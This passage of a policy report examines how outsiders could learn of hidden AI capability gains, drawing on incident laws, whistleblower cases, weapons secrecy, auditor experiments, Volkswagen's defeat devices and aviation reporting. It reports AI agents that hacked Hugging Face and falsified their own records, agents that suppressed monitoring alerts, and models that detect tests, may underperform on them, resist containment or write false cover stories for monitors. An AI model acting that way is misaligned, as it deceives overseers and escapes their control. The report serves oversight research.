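In an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the software company AI Squared, suggested that OpenAI might have a commercial motive for supporting regulation. Large companies can afford more safety staff and monitoring than start-ups, so the rules could be a "moat" protecting OpenAI from competitors. When OpenAI opposed state rules in 2025, it similarly warned that young companies often could not absorb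 the costs. Supporting regulation might also help OpenAI repair its reputation with officials and investors. Kimura accepted that the protections might still be necessary.

SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, so the new rules would create a serious barrier to competition only if California extended them to smaller companies. A bigger weakness is that monitoring doesn't ensure disclosure. Slow detection was the main cause of delay in this case, and better monitoring might have caught the agents in May. But a company could monitor a model closely, learn that it was very good at hacking, and tell nobody.

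The request came ten days before the end of the legislature's session. Legislators passed two other AI bills in August, AB 1405 and SB 813, but SB 53's definition of an incident doesn't seem to have changed as of early December. The next obvious chance to change it is the Department of Technology's first recommended updates, due by January 1, 2027.

Some critics thought California had already rejected a better bill. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits. Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill too.

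### Evidence that companies need not keep

An incident report is of limited use if nobody can check it later. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep.

The Hugging Face case shows why this gap matters. OpenAI and outside experts had to reconstruct other incidents from earlier in the year using old logs, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech. The agents had falsified some of their own records. OpenAI's responders also had to delete accounts and rebuild machines to secure the network, which can destroy traces of an attack. OpenAI preserved at least some of the material, but none of the three state laws would have required it to.

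In early August, about two weeks after OpenAI's admission, 15 state attorneys general sent the company a letter telling it to preserve everything relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). American companies generally have to keep relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but that duty helps only if the company realises that something has gone wrong. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts.

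To investigate a capability gain, officials would also need a copy of the model, because testers can't measure what it can do from logs of what it did on one occasion. OpenAI shut down the prototype and moved its copies into restricted storage, so a later test may still be possible. A preservation rule could require developers to keep the model, its test transcripts and the relevant network logs for, say, two years after an incident. The main drawback is that a stored copy of a dangerous model could be stolen, so the rule would need to set security standards for it.

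Better records alone would not have filled the gaps in the outside review of the attack. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to July 13. Either way, they could not investigate the warning signs in May. They had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Outsiders therefore had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and when.

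### Investigations and California's lawsuit

Prosecutors turned to general laws unrelated to AI incident reporting. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena demanding that OpenAI respond to an investigation into its safeguards. By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also opened an investigation. Bonta already had some influence over the company. He had helped clear its 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

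California sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had investigated openly.

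The lawsuit could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53, so it raises L, the loss from exposure in the deterrence model. But in the complaint, Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. He cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also accuses OpenAI of a "lack of transparency".

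Other developers may decide it is safer to publish less. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A clear duty to report would reduce this disadvantage, because a silent company would be breaking the law. The state could also promise not to fine a company on the basis of a prompt and honest report, while leaving it liable for any harm its model had done.

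## What past whistleblowers revealed, in AI companies and elsewhere

Insiders at AI companies have spoken out often since 2024, mostly about how their employers handle safety. Some have said that unreleased models are far stronger than public ones, but none seems to have published test results showing how much stronger. In other industries, whistleblowers have usually exposed illegal or harmful conduct. The closest precedents for hidden capability are secret weapons programmes, and two well-known programmes kept their most important secrets for at least 15 years.

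### Insiders at AI companies

The table compares six prominent cases.

| Case | What it revealed about capability | Evidence made public | Known cost to those who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Nothing | Contracts and other company papers | One former employee risked equity worth about $1.7 million |
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Companies know more than they publish | None | None known |
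| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A date by which OpenAI was allegedly planning for human-level AI | His own account | OpenAI had already dismissed him |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | General predictions | None | Anthropic equity due to vest in two months |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Little or nothing | His own account | He gave up his job |
| Axios' sources, November 2026 | Unreleased models are far stronger than public ones | Interviews with unnamed people | None known |

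### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold note that the promise covered even criticism based on public facts. Piper's follow-up, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), drew on the contracts themselves, which OpenAI could hardly dispute. The company quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

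Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, had risked losing equity worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI's promise meant he could keep it. The contracts contained nothing about the company's models, but they help explain why former staff had said so little.

A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. Six of them signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems" and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. The letter gave no examples of hidden capabilities. They asked companies not to punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

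Kokotajlo did give one example of a hidden model, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024), a New York Times article published the same day. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. The two companies' joint safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had used an early version of the model without the board's prior review.

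This is a rare case of an insider exposing the secret use of an unreleased model. But GPT-4 had been on sale for over a year by then, so the information came too late to help anyone prepare.

Bullock and Arnold say the controversy over the exit agreements helped convince legislators that AI employees needed more protection. This led to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Congress still has not passed.

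### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or research secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason for firing him rather than warning him again.

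The alleged leak was a document about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Aschenbrenner had removed what he considered sensitive and shared the document with three outside researchers for comment. He said that when he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

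OpenAI disputes that Aschenbrenner's memo led to his dismissal. In *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024), a spokeswoman said that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of its security. The article revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board about the breach, but not the public.

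Neither side has published the memo or the shared document, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI treated even a forecast of its future capabilities as a secret. A forecast is much weaker evidence of capability than a test result, since a company can plan for AGI by 2028 without having anything close to it.

The dismissal did not end Aschenbrenner's career. He then published his forecasts in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, and founded an investment fund. Beri and Baker note that he often mentions "SF-gossip", the rumours that circulate among AI researchers in San Francisco. People in the industry may learn of a capability gain through such gossip long before officials do.

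### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He was a researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and predicted systems that could "hack anything". He also said that senior people toned down their private fears when they spoke to the press. He did not name any unreleased model or give test results in the post.

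Coxon's criticism of safety practice was also general. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later.

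The most specific thing he told Mills about current models was that they can detect when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact". This matters for measuring capability, because a model that detects a test might deliberately do badly on it. But developers had already publicly reported that models can detect tests.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff there must stay six months before any of their equity vests. So he gave up all his Anthropic equity, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, but it was not evidence about any particular model.

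Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside evaluators more access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as a response to wider safety concerns, which also included the Hugging Face attack, so Coxon's post was only part of the reason.

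David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in early October had more to do with how the company works. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that its approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted standards as strict as those of nuclear power, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security.

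Robinson's job probably gave him a good view of test results before each launch. But the passages these outlets quote concern OpenAI's methods, not the strength of its models.

Many other insiders have spoken publicly about policy. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Signing it revealed no confidential information. Their willingness to sign suggests that staff keep quiet about capability largely because the facts are secret, not because they are indifferent to the danger.

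### Three dismissals and a leak about Astra

On September 1, 2026, a month before OpenAI released its Astra model, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, calls the technique "recurrent depth". It lets a model pass information through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so people see less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' written reasoning understandable.

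Outsiders learned from the leak one reason why a coming model was better, but not how much better. The leak was still useful because it gave safety researchers time to object before the release. It could also have helped competitors copy the technique, which a leaked test score would not have done.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three deny leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

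Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had needed that access for recruiting and said she had asked the IT department to remove it.

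OpenAI told Forlini that it had found several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It gave NPR an internal memo that reads, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot discuss publicly. But without a specific explanation, the remaining staff have to guess which conversations could get them fired. The three wrote that this was already making colleagues afraid to speak up.

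The case also exposes a weakness in whistleblower law. Ganz and Koch warn that companies may argue that someone who raises concerns as a routine part of their job is not a whistleblower. California's law also protects only reports to certain officials and colleagues, not to outside evaluators. An employee who told METR about a hidden capability gain could therefore have little protection, even if METR were best able to understand it.

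### Two dozen sources on unreleased models

The most direct public claim about hidden capability came on November 24, 2026, in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

They also said that some internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

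With two dozen sources, it is unlikely that one person invented the story. But colleagues hear the same rumours, so the accounts are not all independent. Some sources may have wanted to encourage a slowdown, while those with shares could benefit from making their company's models sound impressive. The sources did not provide scores that would let outsiders judge what "far more powerful" meant.

Public evidence supports the general claim, since unreleased models had recently contributed to famous mathematical proofs. The companies did not deny it in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

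Mills also reported a debate about whether the companies should stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. If they did, the release gap could grow much larger. Outsiders would no longer learn about each new model when it went on sale, so they would rely more on insiders for information.

The sources seem to have avoided punishment so far by staying anonymous, but their anonymity makes it hard for an official to follow up. A regulator who read the article would not know which model to ask about or who had seen it.

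### Thirty whistleblowers in other fields

AI has produced too few cases to show what usually happens to whistleblowers. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on most cases, preferring interviews with the whistleblower and articles from reputable news outlets.

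Employers retaliated in 17 of the 30 cases and possibly in another three, or 57–67%. The percentages are ranges because the facts of some cases are incomplete. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unfairly, 43–57% suffered harm to their careers, and four received death threats. But speaking up helped the careers of 17–30%.

Moral motives were the most common, but often not the only ones. At least a third of the whistleblowers also had a grudge, and about a quarter had some financial motive. Few had any prospect of an official reward, so the sample cannot show how many more people would come forward if the government paid them.

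The whistleblowers also had reasons besides retaliation to stay silent. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 47% had worried about how other people would treat them. The sample includes only people who eventually spoke, so it leaves out anyone whom these fears kept silent.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. However, where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, and the average was about seven. The reporting process caused part of the delay. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually told an outsider.

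Even a one-year delay would be too long for many capability gains, because a typical whistleblower might reveal the strength of a model that the company had already replaced, as happened in the Bing case.

Four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker suspect the number is low partly because of the lists they chose, since newspapers prefer stories about named people. Because the sample also leaves out reports that achieved nothing, the study cannot show how often whistleblowing works.

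Some of Beri and Baker's findings probably hold more widely. They compare them with a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), which also found mainly moral motives, even though the whistleblowers could receive a share of the money the government recovered. Half of the 26 reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks or insomnia.

Every case in Beri and Baker's sample involved wrongdoing, most often fraud or safety violations. Conscience may be a weaker motive when an employee knows only that a model has become much more capable. An employee who thinks the model will cure diseases, for example, might see nothing to report.

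### How fraud comes to light

Fraud studies provide better statistics than famous cases do, but people often misread them. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law article, write that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures closely match the 2016 *Report to the Nations* from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips revealed 39.1% of cases and internal audits 16.5%.

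Only about half of those tips came from employees, and others came from customers and suppliers. The ACFE's 2024 edition, which covers 1,921 cases, gives similar figures of 43% for tips and 14% for internal audit. Employees therefore revealed a little over a fifth of the cases. The ACFE did not measure whether legal protection encouraged anyone to speak.

Most of these cases also involved people stealing from their own employer, who wanted to know about it. When a developer hides a capability gain, the employer is keeping the secret, so an internal hotline is unlikely to work as well.

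Corporate fraud against outsiders is a closer comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended on several groups, with employees revealing 17% of the cases, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Financial rewards made a large difference. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of the country's health care, and American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues also found that 82% of the employees named in the cases said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

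These percentages describe only discovered frauds. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They compared former clients of Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, with other companies. The former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, which should have exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

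If, as the two studies suggest, a third of frauds come to light and employees reveal 17% of those, employees expose roughly 6% of all frauds. The studies define fraud differently, so the true figure could be well above or below this. The estimate is still far lower than the 40% that supporters of whistleblower laws sometimes quote.

Hidden capability gains could be harder to detect than fraud, because fraud leaves traces in a company's accounts and eventually costs someone money, while a strong model may harm nobody. They could also be easier to detect, because researchers enjoy discussing an impressive model, while people who falsify accounts rarely talk about it. If the chance of exposure were also one in three, a developer would do better to disclose only if it would lose more than three times what it gained from secrecy when exposed.

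### What the SEC's reward programme has achieved

The American securities regulator's reward programme is one of the largest tests of paying whistleblowers. It has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average is about $5 million per person, but a few very large awards make up much of the total. The largest, in 2023, was nearly $279 million. Beri and Baker report that the programme had brought in more than $4 billion in penalties by 2023.

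The figures show that large rewards can attract valuable information, but not how much of it the SEC would have received anyway or how much fraud the programme has prevented.

Finding the useful tips takes a lot of work. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, but more than 14,000 came from two people, according to its annual report. Excluding those, it received about 230 tips for each of the year's 47 awards, though many awards relate to tips from earlier years. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 staff sort through the tips.

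### Secret weapons programmes

A government that hides a weapons programme conceals its capabilities, much like a company with a secret model. Israel hid its nuclear programme from the public for many years, and the Soviet Union did the same with its biological weapons programme, although foreign intelligence agencies had suspicions about both.

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. After leaving his job in 1985, he gave the Sunday Times about 60 photographs he had secretly taken there and a detailed description of how the centre made plutonium. The newspaper had nuclear experts check his evidence. In October 1986 it reported that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had believed.

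Israeli agents had already lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where they drugged him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. His disclosure gave the world new information about Israel's nuclear weapons but had little visible effect on Israel's actions. Israel kept the weapons and still refuses to confirm that it has any.

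Many people already suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu provided evidence of the program's scale. His photographs and technical details let experts estimate the plant's output without visiting it. Outsiders usually lack such evidence of scale for an AI company's internal models.

The Sunday Times reported that about 2,700 people worked at Dimona, but only about 150 could enter the underground plant where Vanunu worked. If the plant had about 150 staff for about 20 years, it produced one public whistleblower in roughly 3,000 person-years, a rate about a sixth of the 0.2% yearly chance in the earlier worked example. One case cannot establish a rate, especially when we know of it only because someone exposed it.

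The Soviet Union created Biopreparat in the early 1970s as a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation and used it to develop biological weapons, despite having signed a treaty that banned them. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and supplied many more details.

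Most of the 30,000 people could not have revealed the whole secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes several layers of cover stories. One was that the work was ordinary civilian research. Another, given to staff with more access, was that they were developing defences against biological weapons. Only a smaller group knew the real purpose.

Even a fatal accident did not expose the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The laboratory was not part of Biopreparat, but a proper investigation could have led to the wider programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

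### Whether large AI projects would leak

These cases are good reasons to doubt that a project will leak just because it is large. Leaks depend more on how many people understand the secret, can contact outsiders safely, and have proof. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, but few of them met all three conditions.

AI companies find secrets harder to keep than the Soviet Union did. Their staff can travel freely and move to competitors, as Coxon did, and they do not face decades in prison for talking to a journalist. The companies also have to impress investors and recruits. A leading developer probably could not hide a much stronger model for a year.

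A company might still hide how strong a model was, or what it was good at. Most staff who use the model for coding would not know that a small team had found it could design a dangerous virus. The company could tell everyone else that the team was working on safety tests, and that might be true.

Leaks would become rarer if a government took control of the most advanced models and classified the work, because insiders would then face criminal penalties for disclosing it. Officials running the project would know about capability gains that were hidden from the public and other countries. The Israeli and Soviet cases would be a better guide to that situation than anything that has happened at an AI company so far.

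Until then, rumours are likely to reach outsiders well before good evidence does. To settle the matter, an insider would need evidence comparable to Vanunu's photographs, such as dated test transcripts or a comparison of the internal model with a public one on the same tasks.

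## Inspections and incident reports in other industries

Outside inspectors can gather evidence without waiting for an insider to come forward. The best test of whether they report what they find honestly is an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Researchers changed how the auditors got their work and pay, and false reports fell by about 80%. Incident reporting has a longer history, but its effects are harder to measure.

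### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The auditor sends the results to the state's pollution board. Originally, the factory chose and paid the auditor. An audit typically cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than it cost to take and analyse the samples properly, so some auditors probably skipped measurements.

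Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
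- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to re-check some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), but the engineers found that only 41% did. Auditors also placed 73% of the factories just under the limit, where a reading is low enough to pass but not suspiciously low. The engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

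Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Many audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the rules, not from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. It used its harshest measures, such as cutting off electricity, in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit but more than 70% of cases over ten times the limit. The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. Capping the most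 extreme readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers believe those readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Even 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. The changes also reinforce each other. If auditors get more money but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or hand it back to the factory. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone checks their readings.

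Two findings give some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system.

Gujarat's pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. In a related experiment, more frequent government inspections were a costly way to reduce pollution because officials had to inspect and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up, according to a grant summary on Grantome.

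### What AI auditors could copy

Random assignment and central payment would be the easiest parts to copy. A public body could randomly assign an evaluator to each developer and pay the evaluators from a levy on the industry. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be a natural place to try this.

Re-checks could also work for AI evaluations, but they would need a different design. If a Gujarat auditor faked ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that engineers would re-check at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If an AI evaluator wrote one report a year and officials re-checked 20% of reports, a dishonest evaluator would face only a 20% chance of a re-check each year. It would be better to have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests in every report. But if the developer gave both teams the same weakened model, both would get the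 same wrong results.

The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy, because it requires a reliable measurement to compare with the auditor's. Engineers who re-test a chimney get a reading close to the truth, but when two teams test the same AI model, the team that puts more effort into elicitation may get a much higher score. If a model breaks into a test network, it clearly has that ability, but if it fails, it may only have had poor instructions. A bonus scheme for AI evaluators should therefore penalise them for missing an ability that a second team finds, not for every difference between the two scores.

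### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that polluted much less in official tests than on the road. The case is the closest commercial parallel to an AI model that performs differently when tested.

American regulators tested car emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while standing still. The test followed a published pattern of speeds. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised this pattern. The software ran the emission controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

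Manufacturers also had to test cars after selling them, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that neither programme found the problem. The EPA had good reason to look for such software, because since the 1970s it had accused manufacturers, including Volkswagen in 1973, of using "defeat devices".

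The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the tests that found the problem, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean and was not looking for fraud, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the testers. It therefore chose cars that met the stricter American standards.

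The university's team put portable measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them on ordinary roads, mainly in California. They drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* The team also tested two of the cars on a dynamometer at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW met the limit, which showed that a diesel car could do so.

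| Date | What happened | Months since road tests began |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2013 | The university tests the three cars | 0–2 |
| May 2014 | It submits its final report to the ICCT | 14 |
| December 2014 | Volkswagen notifies regulators of a voluntary recall | 21 |
| September 3, 2015 | Volkswagen admits to regulators that it used a defeat device | 30 |
| September 18, 2015 | The EPA publicly accuses Volkswagen of breaking the law | 30 |

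The first cars with the software were 2009 models, so Volkswagen had been deceiving regulators for more than four years before the road tests. The company then prolonged the investigation by lying to the EPA, claiming that the high emissions came from a software problem that a recall would fix. Around 2014 it gave cars a software update that it described as an improvement. The update also used the steering wheel's position to recognise tests more reliably, because drivers don't turn the wheel on a dynamometer.

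An insider helped end the deception. In August 2015, according to facts Volkswagen later agreed in court, an employee disobeyed supervisors and told CARB that the cars treated emissions differently in tests. Engineers had objected to the software as early as 2006, but a supervisor told them, in effect, not to get caught. When the employee came forward, CARB had been asking about the road tests for more than a year. Independent measurements can make whistleblowing more likely, because insiders then know that officials already have some of the evidence.

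Regulators moved faster once they knew what to look for. On September 25, 2015, the EPA said it would start screening cars for defeat devices, according to its *Volkswagen Violations*. CARB (2015) used a new screening test alongside the standard one on an Audi and a Volkswagen with larger engines. By November 2, the EPA had accused Volkswagen of using a second defeat device in cars with these engines.

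Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It had already agreed to spend about $11 billion on compensating customers and reducing pollution. The two sums come to about $26,000 per car, more than many of the cars cost new. In the deterrence model, the loss from exposure, L, was very large. The managers presumably thought the detection probability, P, was close to zero, and they would have been nearly right if the cars had faced only the standard tests.

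A developer hiding a capability gain would want its model to do worse in tests than in use, the opposite of what Volkswagen wanted from its cars. A model may also detect a test without anyone programming it to. The nearest equivalent of a road test would be to compare the model's test scores with the quality of its work for the developer's staff. But the West Virginia team could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's help because anyone could buy one, whereas outsiders can't buy or rent an internal model.

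### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

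The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. The programme received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. The airline pilots' union said the FAA should not receive the reports itself, presumably because it could punish the senders. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over in April 1976 and was soon receiving about 400 reports a month. The FAA also offered strong immunity, so NASA's independence may not fully explain the increase.

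NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and staff later remove anything that could identify the sender and destroy the original, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*.

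The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. It gives pilots a selfish reason to report their mistakes, which is probably one of the system's main strengths. But they may be most careful to report the mistakes they think someone else noticed.

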